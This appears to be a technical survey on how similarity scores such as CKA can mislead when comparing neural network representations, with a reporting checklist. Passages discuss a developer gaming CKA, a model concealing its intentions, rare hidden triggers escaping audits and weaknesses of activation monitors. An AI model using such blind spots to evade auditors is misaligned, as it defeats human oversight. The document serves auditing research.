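A single input can produce a large direction. Suppose one sentence out of 1,000 lies about 16 times as far from the centre as a typical sentence, along a direction in which the other sentences don't vary. That sentence accounts for 20% of the variance. If both models have this outlier and are otherwise unrelated, as in the first example, their CKA is again about 0.86. Language models often produce such extreme values, known as massive activations, in a few neurons and token positions.

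An outlier in only one model has the opposite effect. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a set of $n$ representations with a copy in which a single point $\hat{x}$ had moved. As the point moves further away, CKA approaches approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{r}}{n}\cdot\frac{\lVert\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

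where $r$ is the effective number of dimensions and $\hat{x}$ is the point's original position. For a typical point among 10,000, with 100 effective dimensions, the limit is 0.001, even though 9,999 points are exactly where they were. The moved point creates a new direction with almost all the variance, and the original has nothing to match it.

The same thing happens when a whole group of points moves. Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two separate cubes in 1,000 dimensions, then moved one cube away from the other. Distances within each cube stayed the same and a flat boundary still separated the two, but CKA between the original and shifted points fell below 0.2. They repeated the test with a CIFAR-10 network's representations of 10,000 images. Moving one class away from the others brought CKA close to zero, though a single linear classifier still classified both versions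 with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image's representation also lowered CKA drastically, but only when it moved a long way.

A developer could exploit this sensitivity. Davari and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network to preserve its outputs while making all its layers look alike under CKA. Its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5%. When they plotted the last hidden layer, they found that training had pushed part of one class far from everything else, although the objective did not require this.

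Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to cast doubt on linear CKA in general, since many applications may never encounter these changes. Their warning is strongest for models whose training the researcher didn't control or doesn't know about, such as open models downloaded from the internet. Outside auditors often work with such models. Davari and colleagues recommend using several similarity measures and plotting the representations.

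### A small feature can matter as much as a large one

Ding and colleagues' probe shows that BERT's small components contain information about sentiment, but not that BERT uses it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks on tasks where they knew which features mattered. In the simplest experiment, a small network received 32 binary inputs and had to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to report both perfectly, even for inputs it hadn't seen in training.

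Lampinen and colleagues then examined the last layer before the outputs. Both features have the same role there, because each output only has to read off a yes or no. They measured how much of the layer's variance each feature explained by predicting the activations $\phi(x)$ from the feature's value $f(x)$. With both centred on zero and the weights $w$ fitted on separate inputs, the variance fraction is

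$$R^2_f=1-\frac{\sum_i\lVert\phi(x_i)-w f(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}$$

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up for neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. If each feature lies along one principal component, CKA gives the easy feature about a hundred times the weight of the hard one.

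A plot of the first two principal components shows two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, but doesn't show the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature. Its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four components. Someone who studied only the plot would conclude that the network computes only the easy feature.

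The hard feature took up less variance than the easy one, but it still controlled half of the network's output. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the average activations with the hard feature present and absent, and added or subtracted multiples of it. This flipped the network's answer about the hard feature on every test input, and it changed no answers about the easy feature unless the multiple was extremely large. Flipping answers about the hard feature also took a smaller change in activations than flipping answers about the easy one, because the hard feature took up less variance.

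### Where the imbalance comes from

One cause is the order in which the network learns the features. It learns the easy feature almost at once, and the variance that this feature explains keeps growing long afterwards, especially while performance on the hard feature is improving. When Lampinen and colleagues taught the network the hard feature first, the gap between the variance explained by the two features narrowed but didn't close.

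The other cause is that a network can encode a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, it can compute "exactly one of $X$ and $Y$ is true" as "at least one is true, but not both" or as "$X$ without $Y$, or $Y$ without $X$". The two methods need different intermediate results and leave different patterns of activity. Lampinen and colleagues credited the hard feature with all such patterns by predicting the activations from every possible combination of the feature's inputs instead of from its final value. This alone left a large gap. When the network also learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature came out slightly ahead.

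Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. In Transformers, features took up more variance if the model had to output them earlier or if they had more possible values.

Easy features don't always dominate, so a feature's difficulty alone isn't enough to predict its share of the variance. Plain convolutional networks that classified an object's colour, texture and shape used most variance for colour, the easiest feature. ResNets doing the same task used most for shape, even though they too learned colour first. Small networks trained with Adam, a common training algorithm, and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, ended up using slightly more variance for the hard feature than for the easy one.

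### Networks with the same task that look different

These imbalances also affect comparisons between networks. Lampinen and colleagues trained many small networks, each on a pair of features, and compared them using RSA with straight-line distances. Networks trained on the same two hard features looked less similar to one another than to networks trained only on easy features of the same inputs. If the score reflected what the networks compute, those trained on the same two features would have looked most alike. Results with cosine distances were similar.

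A third kind of network, trained on one easy and one hard feature, looked very similar to networks trained on the easy feature alone and very different from those trained on the hard feature alone. The similarity to the first group is real, since both compute the easy feature, but the scores barely reflect that the third kind also computes the hard one.

The several encodings help explain why the hard networks look so different from one another. Two networks can compute the same hard feature through different intermediate steps, which spread its variance over directions that don't match. A low similarity score between the two networks then reflects a real difference in those steps, but not in what the networks can do.

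### What this means for a feature such as concealed intent

Suppose a model represents whether it is hiding its intentions from the user. This feature would probably be abstract, nonlinear and rare in training, all of which were associated with low variance in most of these experiments. Two models could then have a high CKA even if only one has the feature, or if both represent it differently.

This is an inference from small networks with a few artificial features, and it could be wrong for large language models. Text is full of characters who lie, so a feature related to deception might be common and strongly represented. The exceptions among ResNets and training methods are another reason not to assume the answer. Researchers would have to measure the feature's variance fraction in the model they are assessing, using inputs where they know whether the feature is active.

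A feature's weight in the score depends on the choice of inputs, even if the model represents the feature strongly. If a feature shifts the activations by a fixed amount $a$ on a share $q$ of the inputs, its variance is $a^2q(1-q)$. A feature active on one input in 1,000 has about 250 times less variance than one that causes the same shift on half of the inputs, and about 60,000 times less weight in CKA. If it is active on none of the test inputs, it has no weight. Researchers who compare models on ordinary captions could miss a rare trigger for this reason alone.

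### What representational analysis can still show

Lampinen and colleagues still think comparing representations can be informative, because the features that dominate the variance do affect behaviour, and a high score between two networks can correctly identify a computation they share. A complete account of what the networks compute is harder to obtain. They worry about a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features that produce strong signals and neglect others that matter just as much.

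The size of a feature can also affect later learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on top of their networks to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. A monitor trained on a language model's activations might also rely mainly on large features. If so, knowing which features are large would help predict the monitor's mistakes.

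A score that ignored variance wouldn't readily solve the problem, because it would give noise the same weight as signal. In the two-feature network, for example, all but two dimensions of the last layer are irrelevant to the output. Sparse autoencoders also favour high-variance features, because they are trained to reduce squared error. Intervening on a feature can confirm that it affects behaviour, but researchers usually choose which features to test using the same variance-weighted methods. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend first characterising everything the system does, then checking which behaviours the known features fail to explain.

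They offer two interpretations of the convergence that other researchers report. The pessimistic one is that models agree mainly on the easiest features, which dominate every model's representations even if other features matter more. The optimistic one is that the task, the learning process and the need for efficient computation all limit which representations a network can learn.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, give the optimistic reading a mathematical form. They argue that for networks with little spare capacity and a sufficiently hard task, the choice of similarity measure hardly matters. In one theorem, a linear map plus a constant shift carries network A's activity exactly onto network B's at two adjacent layers. Every neuron of A whose nonlinear response the task really uses must then have a counterpart in B, up to rescaling. The share of A's neurons with a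 counterpart is at least

$$\frac{m}{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of neurons in A's layer and $m$ is the smallest number of such neurons with which a network of that design can solve the task. The reasoning is that each neuron bends the network's response at a particular threshold, and a linear map can't hide the bend.

The theorem doesn't apply to two models just because they have a high CKA. It requires the map to reproduce the small directions as exactly as the large ones. In the first example above, the CKA is 0.86, but no linear map recovers more than 20% of the variance. Yamins and Nayebi also prove versions for approximate matches, which guarantee less as the errors grow. Spare capacity weakens the guarantee even when the match is perfect. If a layer has 4,096 neurons and the task requires only 400 of them, the theorem guarantees counterparts for only about 10% of the layer's neurons.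 The networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained had far more dimensions than their outputs needed, which may be why they could learn the same hard tasks and still look different.

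## Reporting variance fractions and removing principal components

A linear CKA of 0.86 can come from a single shared direction that holds a fifth of the variance, and the score alone can't distinguish this case from broad agreement. Researchers can tell the two apart by reporting how much of each model's variance the agreement covers, or by removing the leading principal components and checking whether the agreement remains. Both methods use activations that the researchers have already collected.

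### How much of each model the agreement covers

The simplest option is to publish each model's *spectrum*, its list of variance fractions from largest to smallest. The first ten fractions and the effective number of dimensions usually show whether a few directions dominate. Because CKA squares the fractions, a PC1 with 97% of a model's variance contributes 0.94 to the sum of squares, while all the other components together contribute at most $0.03^2=0.0009$. CKA then depends almost entirely on whether a large direction in the other model matches PC1.

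The next quantity is the share of variance in the matched subspace. One way to find matched directions is the singular value decomposition of $Y^{\top}X$, the table of covariances between the two models' neurons. It pairs perpendicular directions in model A with perpendicular directions in model B, starting with the pair that covaries most. The researcher keeps the pairs that still correlate above chance on new inputs. If the columns of $V_X$ are model A's directions in those pairs, the share of model A's variance that they cover is

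$$s_X=\frac{\lVert XV_X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}$$

and $s_Y$ is the same for model B. Both numbers are needed, because the same shared structure could cover 60% of one model's variance and 5% of the other's.

The last quantity is *held-out variance explained*. The researcher fits a linear map from model A to model B on some of the inputs, computes the regression $R^2$ on the others, and then does the same from B to A. This can also hide a dominant component. Variance adds up across perpendicular directions, so if PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of the predicted model's variance,

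$$R^2=w_1R^2_{\mathrm{PC1}}+(1-w_1)R^2_{\mathrm{rest}}$$

With $w_1=0.97$, a map that predicts PC1 perfectly and nothing else has an $R^2$ of 0.97. It's therefore worth reporting $R^2_{\mathrm{rest}}$ separately.

### The removal curve

Principal-component removal tests the same thing from the other side. The procedure is as follows.

1. Set some inputs aside, and use them to compute each model's mean activation and principal components. If the researcher fits the components on the inputs to be scored, one odd input can become a component of its own and vanish from the comparison.
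2. On the remaining inputs, subtract the mean and project out the first $k$ components of each model. If the columns of $V_k$ are those components, this gives $X_k=X-XV_kV_k^{\top}$.
3. Centre the result again and compute the similarity score.
4. Shuffle the inputs and recompute the null baseline for this $k$.
5. Repeat for $k=0$, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, and plot the score, the baseline and the variance that remains.
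6. As a control, repeat the procedure with $k$ random directions. Removing ten random directions out of 4,096 should change very little.

The fourth step, recomputing the baseline, is needed because removing a component changes it. Suppose two unrelated models each have 97% of their variance in PC1 and the rest spread evenly over 300 directions. Each model has about 1.06 effective dimensions, so with normally distributed activations and 1,000 inputs, the CKA baseline is about 0.001. Projecting out PC1 raises the effective number of dimensions to 300 and the baseline to 0.23. Anyone who kept the old baseline would mistake a score of 0.23 for agreement that had survived removal. Debiased CKA largely avoids this shift.

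If removing one or two principal components drops the score to the baseline, the score came from those components. The models' agreement on them may still be real and even important, but the score doesn't support claims about anything else in the models.

A plateau means that the agreement extends beyond the leading components, but how far depends on how much variance remains. If the first ten components account for 30% of the variance, a plateau up to $k=10$ is good evidence about the remaining 70% as a whole, but a feature that accounts for 0.01% could still be missing from one model without moving the curve.

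The score can also rise when the removed component is large in one model and has no counterpart in the other, because that component kept the score low even though the rest of the representations were similar. The rise counts only if it exceeds the rise in the baseline.

Many real curves will probably slope gently downwards, because high-variance directions tend to recur more reliably than low-variance ones. For such curves, reporting the variance remaining at each point is more informative than saying whether the agreement survived.

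Researchers removed leading components long before the current debate, though usually to improve representations rather than to test a comparison. In *All-but-the-Top* (2018), Mu and Viswanath subtracted the average vector and the first few principal components from sets of word vectors, which improved the vectors' performance on tests of word similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that a few "rogue dimensions", often only one to three, dominated the cosine similarity between representations in Transformer language models. These dimensions were often not the ones that mattered to the model's behaviour.

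Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, used CKA to compare GPT-2's representations of clean and corrupted text. They first dropped the five neurons whose activity varied most on the clean text, citing Davari and colleagues on CKA's sensitivity to outliers. This is a sensible precaution, but a single cutoff doesn't show how the similarity score changes with the number of neurons dropped. Dropping neurons also differs from dropping principal components, since a component can be spread over many neurons.

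### Massive activations

Removing principal components matters especially in language models because of massive activations, the extreme values mentioned earlier, which often occur at the first token. Sun and colleagues (2024) showed that these values can be nearly the same regardless of the text. Massive activations are closely tied to *attention sinks*, tokens that receive most of a head's attention when no other token is relevant. Each attention head in a Transformer distributes a fixed total of attention over the tokens so far, and in such cases many heads place most of it on a token with massive activations.

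Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect on variance in ten language models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B. In the middle layers, PC1 held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. In GPT-2 it held about 97%, or 31 times as much as all other directions combined, although only 1.4% of tokens had unusually large activations. To produce that much variance, these tokens must lie nearly 50 times as far from the other tokens as a typical token lies from the centre.

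Training produces this dominance, and it varies by layer. In Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers numbered from 0, PC1's share was 5% at the input embeddings, 21% at layer 1, 59% at layer 2 and 93% at layer 3. It stayed above 90% until layer 7 and dropped to 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies, the share never exceeded about 5%.

If PC1 in each of two such models merely separates the first token from the rest, comparing them token by token would give a linear CKA close to 1 even if the models had nothing else in common. Averaging over each passage doesn't solve the problem. If the first token adds the same huge vector to every passage, the average for a 4-token caption includes that vector divided by 4, and the average for a 64-token caption includes it divided by 64. Both models then have a high-variance direction that tracks caption length. The clipping that Huh and colleagues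 applied should limit this effect.

Image models can have the same problem. In DINOv2, PC1 accounted for 96% of the variance across image patches at one middle layer. The share was 4% in a version trained with *registers*, extra tokens where the network can store such values instead.

### How PC1 hides reconstruction error

Delisle and Tan's main concern is how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders. The usual measure of quality is the share of variance that the autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ explains, or equivalently the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

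$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. Let the total variance be $T$, so that PC1 accounts for $w_1T$ and everything else for $(1-w_1)T$. The squared error splits in the same way, into a part $E_1$ along PC1 and a part $E_\perp$ outside it. Dividing each part by its own variance gives

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{total}}=\frac{E_1+E_\perp}{T}=w_1\underbrace{\frac{E_1}{w_1T}}_{\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{PC1}}}+(1-w_1)\underbrace{\frac{E_\perp}{(1-w_1)T}}_{\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{rest}}}$$

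The autoencoders rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly, with less than 0.3% of the total error along it. The first term is therefore negligible, and

$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{rest}}}{\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{total}}}\approx\frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

If PC1 holds a fraction v of the variance, the reported figure understates the error on the remaining components by a factor of 1/(1 − v). That factor is ten when PC1 holds 90% of the variance and a thousand when it holds 99.9%. The measured ratios matched this formula to within 0.2%.

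| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside PC1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.0% | 14.9% | 14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B thus explains 99.96% of the variance but misses a third of the variance outside PC1. Someone who read only the first figure would expect it to miss almost nothing. It still does better than keeping the next 64 principal components, which would miss 59% of the variance outside PC1.

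How much this affects published dictionaries depends on how their developers processed the activations. The ratio of error outside PC1 to total error was only slightly above 1 for OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries and most of those in two other public collections. In Gemma Scope 2, it was typically about 2. For Qwen Scope, it was about 99, but it fell to about 1.03 in the early and middle layers after Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of activations with extreme size, as Qwen Scope's developers had done in training. For one GPT-2 dictionary, they measured a ratio of 10.9 on the original activations and 1.03 on normalised ones. A variance fraction therefore means little without a description of the preprocessing.

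### Features that change from one training run to the next

PC1 also affected which features looked important. Delisle and Tan trained several autoencoders on each model, changing only the random seed. They ranked each autoencoder's features by how much setting a feature to zero worsened the language model's predictions. They counted a feature as *shared* if some feature from another run pointed in a similar direction, with a cosine of at least 0.7.

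Surprisingly, the most important features recurred less reliably than randomly chosen ones. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. Three Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B showed much the same pattern.

The explanation is that an autoencoder can rebuild a large value along PC1 in more than one way. If PC1 points north, the autoencoder can use one feature that points north, or two that point north-east and north-west, because their eastward and westward parts cancel. These autoencoders could use at most 64 active features per token, but their training did not penalise large values, so nothing in it favoured the single northward feature. Different runs learned different combinations. Delisle and Tan call the features in such a combination *tiles*. Each dictionary had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its active features,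 and at most 2.6% of the tiles recurred in another run.

Tiles rank as important because deleting one breaks the cancellation. Deleting the north-west feature, for example, leaves a large eastward error. Delisle and Tan checked this by deleting only the part of each top feature outside PC1, which left the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In four models, this alone caused 88–100% of the damage. They also penalized large feature activations to discourage indirect combinations. In GPT-2, this raised sharing among the top 50 features from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active features and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

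Their proposed repair, *bypass*, trains the autoencoder on activations without PC1, then adds PC1 back to the reconstruction before passing it to the language model. Sharing among the top 50 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models and hardly changed in the two Gemma models, where it was already about 90%. Reconstruction outside PC1 improved in every model, by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the others. Leaving features with a noticeable PC1 component out of the ranking, without retraining, increased sharing about as much.

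Bypass changed which features ranked highest, but it didn't make sparse autoencoders reproducible in general. The share of *all* features that recurred stayed between 44% and 68% with or without it.

Delisle and Tan also computed a removal curve for Pythia-160M. They removed between 0 and 50 components before training and measured how much the top 50 features were shared between two runs.

| Components removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
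|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-50 features shared | 4% | 86% | 90% | 84% | 80% | 74% | 84% |

Removing the first component produces nearly all of the change. Removing more components makes little further difference, apart from some scatter, as one might expect from two runs. This is good evidence that PC1, rather than the leading components in general, caused the problem in this model.

All these sharing figures come from comparing sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of *one* language model, so they don't show that two language models have similar features, with or without PC1. The algebra does carry over to comparisons between language models, because it applies to any score that adds up squared errors or variances, including regression $R^2$.

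The study comes closest to comparing models in its test of *crosscoders*, dictionaries that reconstruct two sets of activations at once and that researchers use to find differences between models. One crosscoder covered two layers of Pythia-1.4B, and another covered a checkpoint from midway through training and the final one. Separate runs shared 2–4% of their top features with standard training and 93% with PC1 removed from both inputs. Removing a random direction from each input didn't help. Without removing PC1, a safety team using a crosscoder to find changes between two checkpoints might spend its time on features that a second run wouldn't reproduce.

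### Removals that changed a comparison

In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models represent negation in the same way in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. For each language, they averaged the difference between a model's activations on negated sentences and on matching affirmative ones. Adding the resulting direction while the model translated a sentence could insert a negation, and subtracting it could remove one. Directions from one language usually worked in the others.

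They also measured the cosine between the directions for different languages, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. In the Gemma models, one neuron had massive activations, so they set that neuron to zero and measured again.

| Model | One neuron's share of the direction's squared length | Mean cosine, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.2–53% | 0.540 | 0.642 |
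| Gemma-3-4B | 86–93% | 0.960 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84–93% | 0.965 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.1–4% | 0.679 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0–1% | 0.667 | 0.668 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1–2% | 0.658 | 0.657 |

Simple arithmetic accounts for the inflated values. If one neuron holds a share $\rho$ of the squared length of two directions, with the same sign in both, then

$$\cos=\rho+(1-\rho)\cos_{\mathrm{rest}}$$

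For $\rho=0.89$ and a remaining cosine of 0.643, this gives 0.96, the value for Gemma-3-4B. In Gemma-3-1B, the neuron accounted for more than half of the squared length in one language and almost none in another. It therefore lowered the cosine between the directions, which rose when Nguyen and colleagues removed the neuron.

In the raw figures, the two larger Gemma models appear to share negation across languages far more than the other four models do. After the correction, all six fall between 0.64 and 0.68. Removing the neuron changed steering success rates in each Gemma model by less than one percentage point on average and by at most four, so in this case the dominant part of the similarity was irrelevant to the behaviour being steered. However, the study compares languages within each model, and it removes a neuron rather than a principal component.

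Leaving out the first token is sometimes enough to stop PC1 from dominating the variance. Delisle and Tan found that this lowered PC1's share from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. When they ignored the first token while ranking GPT-2's features, the overlap between runs in the top 50 rose from 5.5% to 70% without any retraining. But PC1's share only fell from 96% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B, and it stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Even in Llama-3.1-8B, PC1 still accounted for 91% if the text lacked the special marker that normally opens it. It is therefore still necessary to check the spectrum after excluding the first token.

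The variance fraction also depends on the length of the texts. At one layer of Pythia-160M, PC1 accounted for 88% of the variance in passages of 128 tokens, 67% in passages of 512 and 33% in passages of 2,049, where opening tokens are a smaller share of the tokens. Two studies of the same layer could therefore correctly report very different fractions if they used passages of different lengths.

A few components may also shape CKA scores between layers of a single model. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) computed CKA between each layer of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and its neighbours, using the last token of each input. On one dataset, the score dropped sharply at layers 4 and 12. They also used CCA to compare only the leading components of neighbouring layers. The first component hardly changed between layers. The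 first three together showed drops at the same layers as CKA, but the pattern disappeared with the first ten.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the second and third components account for most of the shifts in CKA. On four datasets, the rank correlation between CKA and the agreement of the top three components was between 0.86 and 0.95. On a fifth it was 0.41, and adding a fourth component raised it to 0.79. These are correlations between two curves, so a more direct test would be to project out the first three components at every layer and check whether the drops in CKA disappear.

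### What removal can get wrong

A model may still depend on a component that has been removed from a comparison. Delisle and Tan fixed PC1 at its average value inside several running models and measured the *loss*, the penalty for poor next-token predictions. They then fixed PC1 at its average for each token position instead.

| Model | Loss, unedited | PC1 at its overall mean | PC1 at its mean for the position | One random direction at its mean |
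|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 | 3.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 | 2.59 |

Removing PC1 damages all three models and leaves Qwen almost unable to predict text. In GPT-2 and Llama, though, replacing PC1 with a fixed value for each position returns the loss almost to its original level, so PC1's contribution to their predictions scarcely depends on the content of the text. Probes on GPT-2's activations support this, with an average accuracy on four text-classification tasks of 80.0% both with and without PC1, and 38% on PC1 alone. Removing such a component seems right for a claim about which concepts two models share, but it would hide something essential to a claim about how the models work.

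Other leading components do affect what a model writes. Liu and colleagues removed components from layer 12 of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat while it answered multiple-choice questions. When they removed the first component, 87% of the answers kept their meaning, and most of the changes were to stock phrases such as an opening "Sure!". In their example with the first three removed, the model went through the options one by one and gave reasons for each. The same removals at layers 6 and 20 didn't affect the final answers. The CIFAR-10 networks that Kornblith and colleagues studied shared about ten dimensions, one for each class, so removing ten components could delete what the networks had learned in common.

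Researchers can also try several cut-offs and pick the one that suits their argument. Publishing the results for every cut-off mostly solves this, but some cut-offs are still arbitrary. When two components have almost the same variance, principal component analysis can return any mixture of them, and a slightly different sample of inputs may swap their order. Removing only one of them then has no clear meaning, so it's better to cut where the spectrum has a visible gap.

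Removing the top $k$ components from both models can remove different content from each. Suppose model A's first component corresponds to model B's third. Setting $k=1$ removes the component from model A but leaves its counterpart in model B, which lowers the similarity score regardless of how well the other directions match. Setting $k=3$ removes both. A table of correlations between the two models' leading components would reveal such cases.

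Removing components also amplifies noise. Suppose PC1 accounts for 97% of the variance, structure that any training run would learn accounts for 2%, and noise specific to one run accounts for 1%. Once PC1 is removed, noise makes up a third of the remaining variance, so the similarity score can fall a long way even if the models agree on everything that matters. One check is to apply the same removal to two training runs of the same model, if available. If their score falls just as steeply, the fall is weak evidence that two different models disagree.

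Rescaling all components to roughly equal variance, known as *whitening*, avoids the cut-off but makes the noise problem worse, because low-variance directions then count as much as high-variance ones. When Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on whitened activations from Qwen-2.5-7B, the error outside PC1 fell by 39%, but the total error rose to 2.4 times its usual value.

### A reporting checklist

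A study that uses a similarity score to argue that two models represent the same things should:

- state the layers, the length of the texts, any clipping or normalisation, and whether the first token and special tokens are included;
- give the first ten variance fractions and the effective number of dimensions for each model;
- give the share of each model's variance that the matched subspace covers;
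- give held-out variance explained in both directions, overall and outside PC1;
- plot the score and its null baseline after removing 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 components fitted on separate inputs, along with the variance that remains;
- add the same curve for random directions and, if possible, for two training runs of one model;
- choose the cut-off for any headline figure before computing the scores;
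- test what the removed components do by changing them inside each model.

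## Does a shared representation mean a shared computation?

Two models' representations can agree well above chance, across most of their variance, even if the models use what they share differently. This limits what we can conclude from a high similarity score. We can also conclude only so much from a low score, because two models can give the same answers from representations that look unrelated.

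### Same answers, different representations

The simplest network that can give the same answers from different representations has two layers and no nonlinearity. It multiplies an input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ to get a hidden representation, then multiplies that by $W_2$ to get its output:

$$\hat y=W_2W_1x$$

Only the product $W_2W_1$ affects the output, so many pairs of matrices compute the same function. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives every pair that solves a given task as well as possible. These pairs differ in two ways. The first layer can stretch the hidden representation if the second layer undoes the stretching, and it can pass on information the task doesn't need if the second layer ignores or cancels it.

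Together, these freedoms allow almost any hidden representation. Braun and colleagues took a network that places items in a hierarchy and chose weights that arrange the items' representations in the shape of an elephant while keeping the outputs optimal. They also took a nonlinear network trained to recognise handwritten digits and reshaped its activations on 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before.

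Ordinary training doesn't produce elephants, and the same study suggests a reason. Suppose small random errors disturb the weights. The hidden activity multiplies any error in $W_2$, and $W_2$ multiplies any error in $W_1$. With suitably scaled errors, the expected loss therefore rises with

$$\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$$

where the columns of $X$ are the training inputs. If a network with one hidden neuron has to turn an input of 1 into an output of 6, weights of 1 and 6 give a sum of 37, while two weights of $\sqrt6$ give only 12. In the networks that best withstand such errors, the task determines the hidden representation up to a rotation. Good performance on new data doesn't have this effect, and neither does robustness to noisy inputs.

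Common training methods also favour small weights, which may help explain why separately trained networks agree as often as they do. But a network that minimises its weights generally has a different geometry from one that minimises its hidden activity, so the two can compute the same function and still score below the maximum on RSA. When Braun and colleagues let networks drift at random among equally good solutions, regression scores depended mainly on which kind of solution the networks had, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function.

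### Outputs that nearly match

One might expect the last layer to leave less freedom, because its representation produces the output probabilities directly. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models of the form

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y'))}$$

where $f(x)$ is the last-layer representation and $g(y)$ is the output vector for label or token $y$. Many language models have this form. If two such models assign exactly the same probabilities everywhere, and their vectors span the whole space, an invertible linear map turns one representation into the other.

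Real models never match exactly, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that a near-match guarantees much less than an exact match. They measure closeness by *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average gap between two models' log probabilities, weighted by the probabilities that one of them assigns. Suppose one model places each picture near the output vector for its label, with trucks between cars and ships. A second model places trucks between cars and horses instead, moving the pictures and the output vectors together. Lengthening all the output vectors makes both models give the right label so much probability that the other labels hardly affect the KL divergence, but the two arrangements stay different. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001.

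Similarity does follow under a stricter condition. The *log-likelihood variance distance* compares the models' log probabilities after rescaling them, and it counts unlikely labels as much as likely ones. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, then

$$\text{dissimilarity of representations}\le 2M\epsilon$$

where $M$ is the number of dimensions and a dissimilarity of 0 means a match up to certain linear maps. The bound is informative only when it is below 1. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, $\epsilon$ would have to be below about 0.0001.

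Nielsen and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with two-dimensional last layers. Two of them had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55, and their truck clusters had different neighbours. Equal performance therefore doesn't guarantee equal representations. However, the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, so the example is further from the theorem than it looks. Two dimensions are also unusually restrictive, because a cluster on a circle has only two neighbours. In tests on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations, as expected from the capacity argument for convergence.

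*Homomorphic encryption*, the extreme case, lets a computer calculate with encrypted data. Each step produces an encrypted result that decrypts to the result of the same step on the original data. Lampinen and colleagues point out that such a system can carry out any algebraic computation on representations that cryptographers designed to resist decoding. Two copies with different keys would run the same program step by step, but an ordinary similarity score would probably show no similarity between their representations. This example shows what is possible, but it provides little evidence about what trained networks do. Homomorphic encryption is also too slow for many practical uses.

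### One representation, two uses

Conversely, two models can have the same representations but compute different outputs, which is easy to arrange by having them share every layer except the last. This can happen even in the linear networks where the task determines the representations. If one network learns to output $y$ and another learns to output $-y$, the formulas in *Not all solutions are created equal* give both the same table of dot products between the inputs' representations. A network that outputs $+1$ for dangerous requests and $-1$ for safe ones could therefore have a CKA of 1 with a network that does the reverse.

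Those two networks are easy to tell apart because their outputs are opposite. It is harder to distinguish models that give the same answers for different reasons. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) shows that model stitching can fail to distinguish them, even though it makes model B's later layers work from model A's representation.

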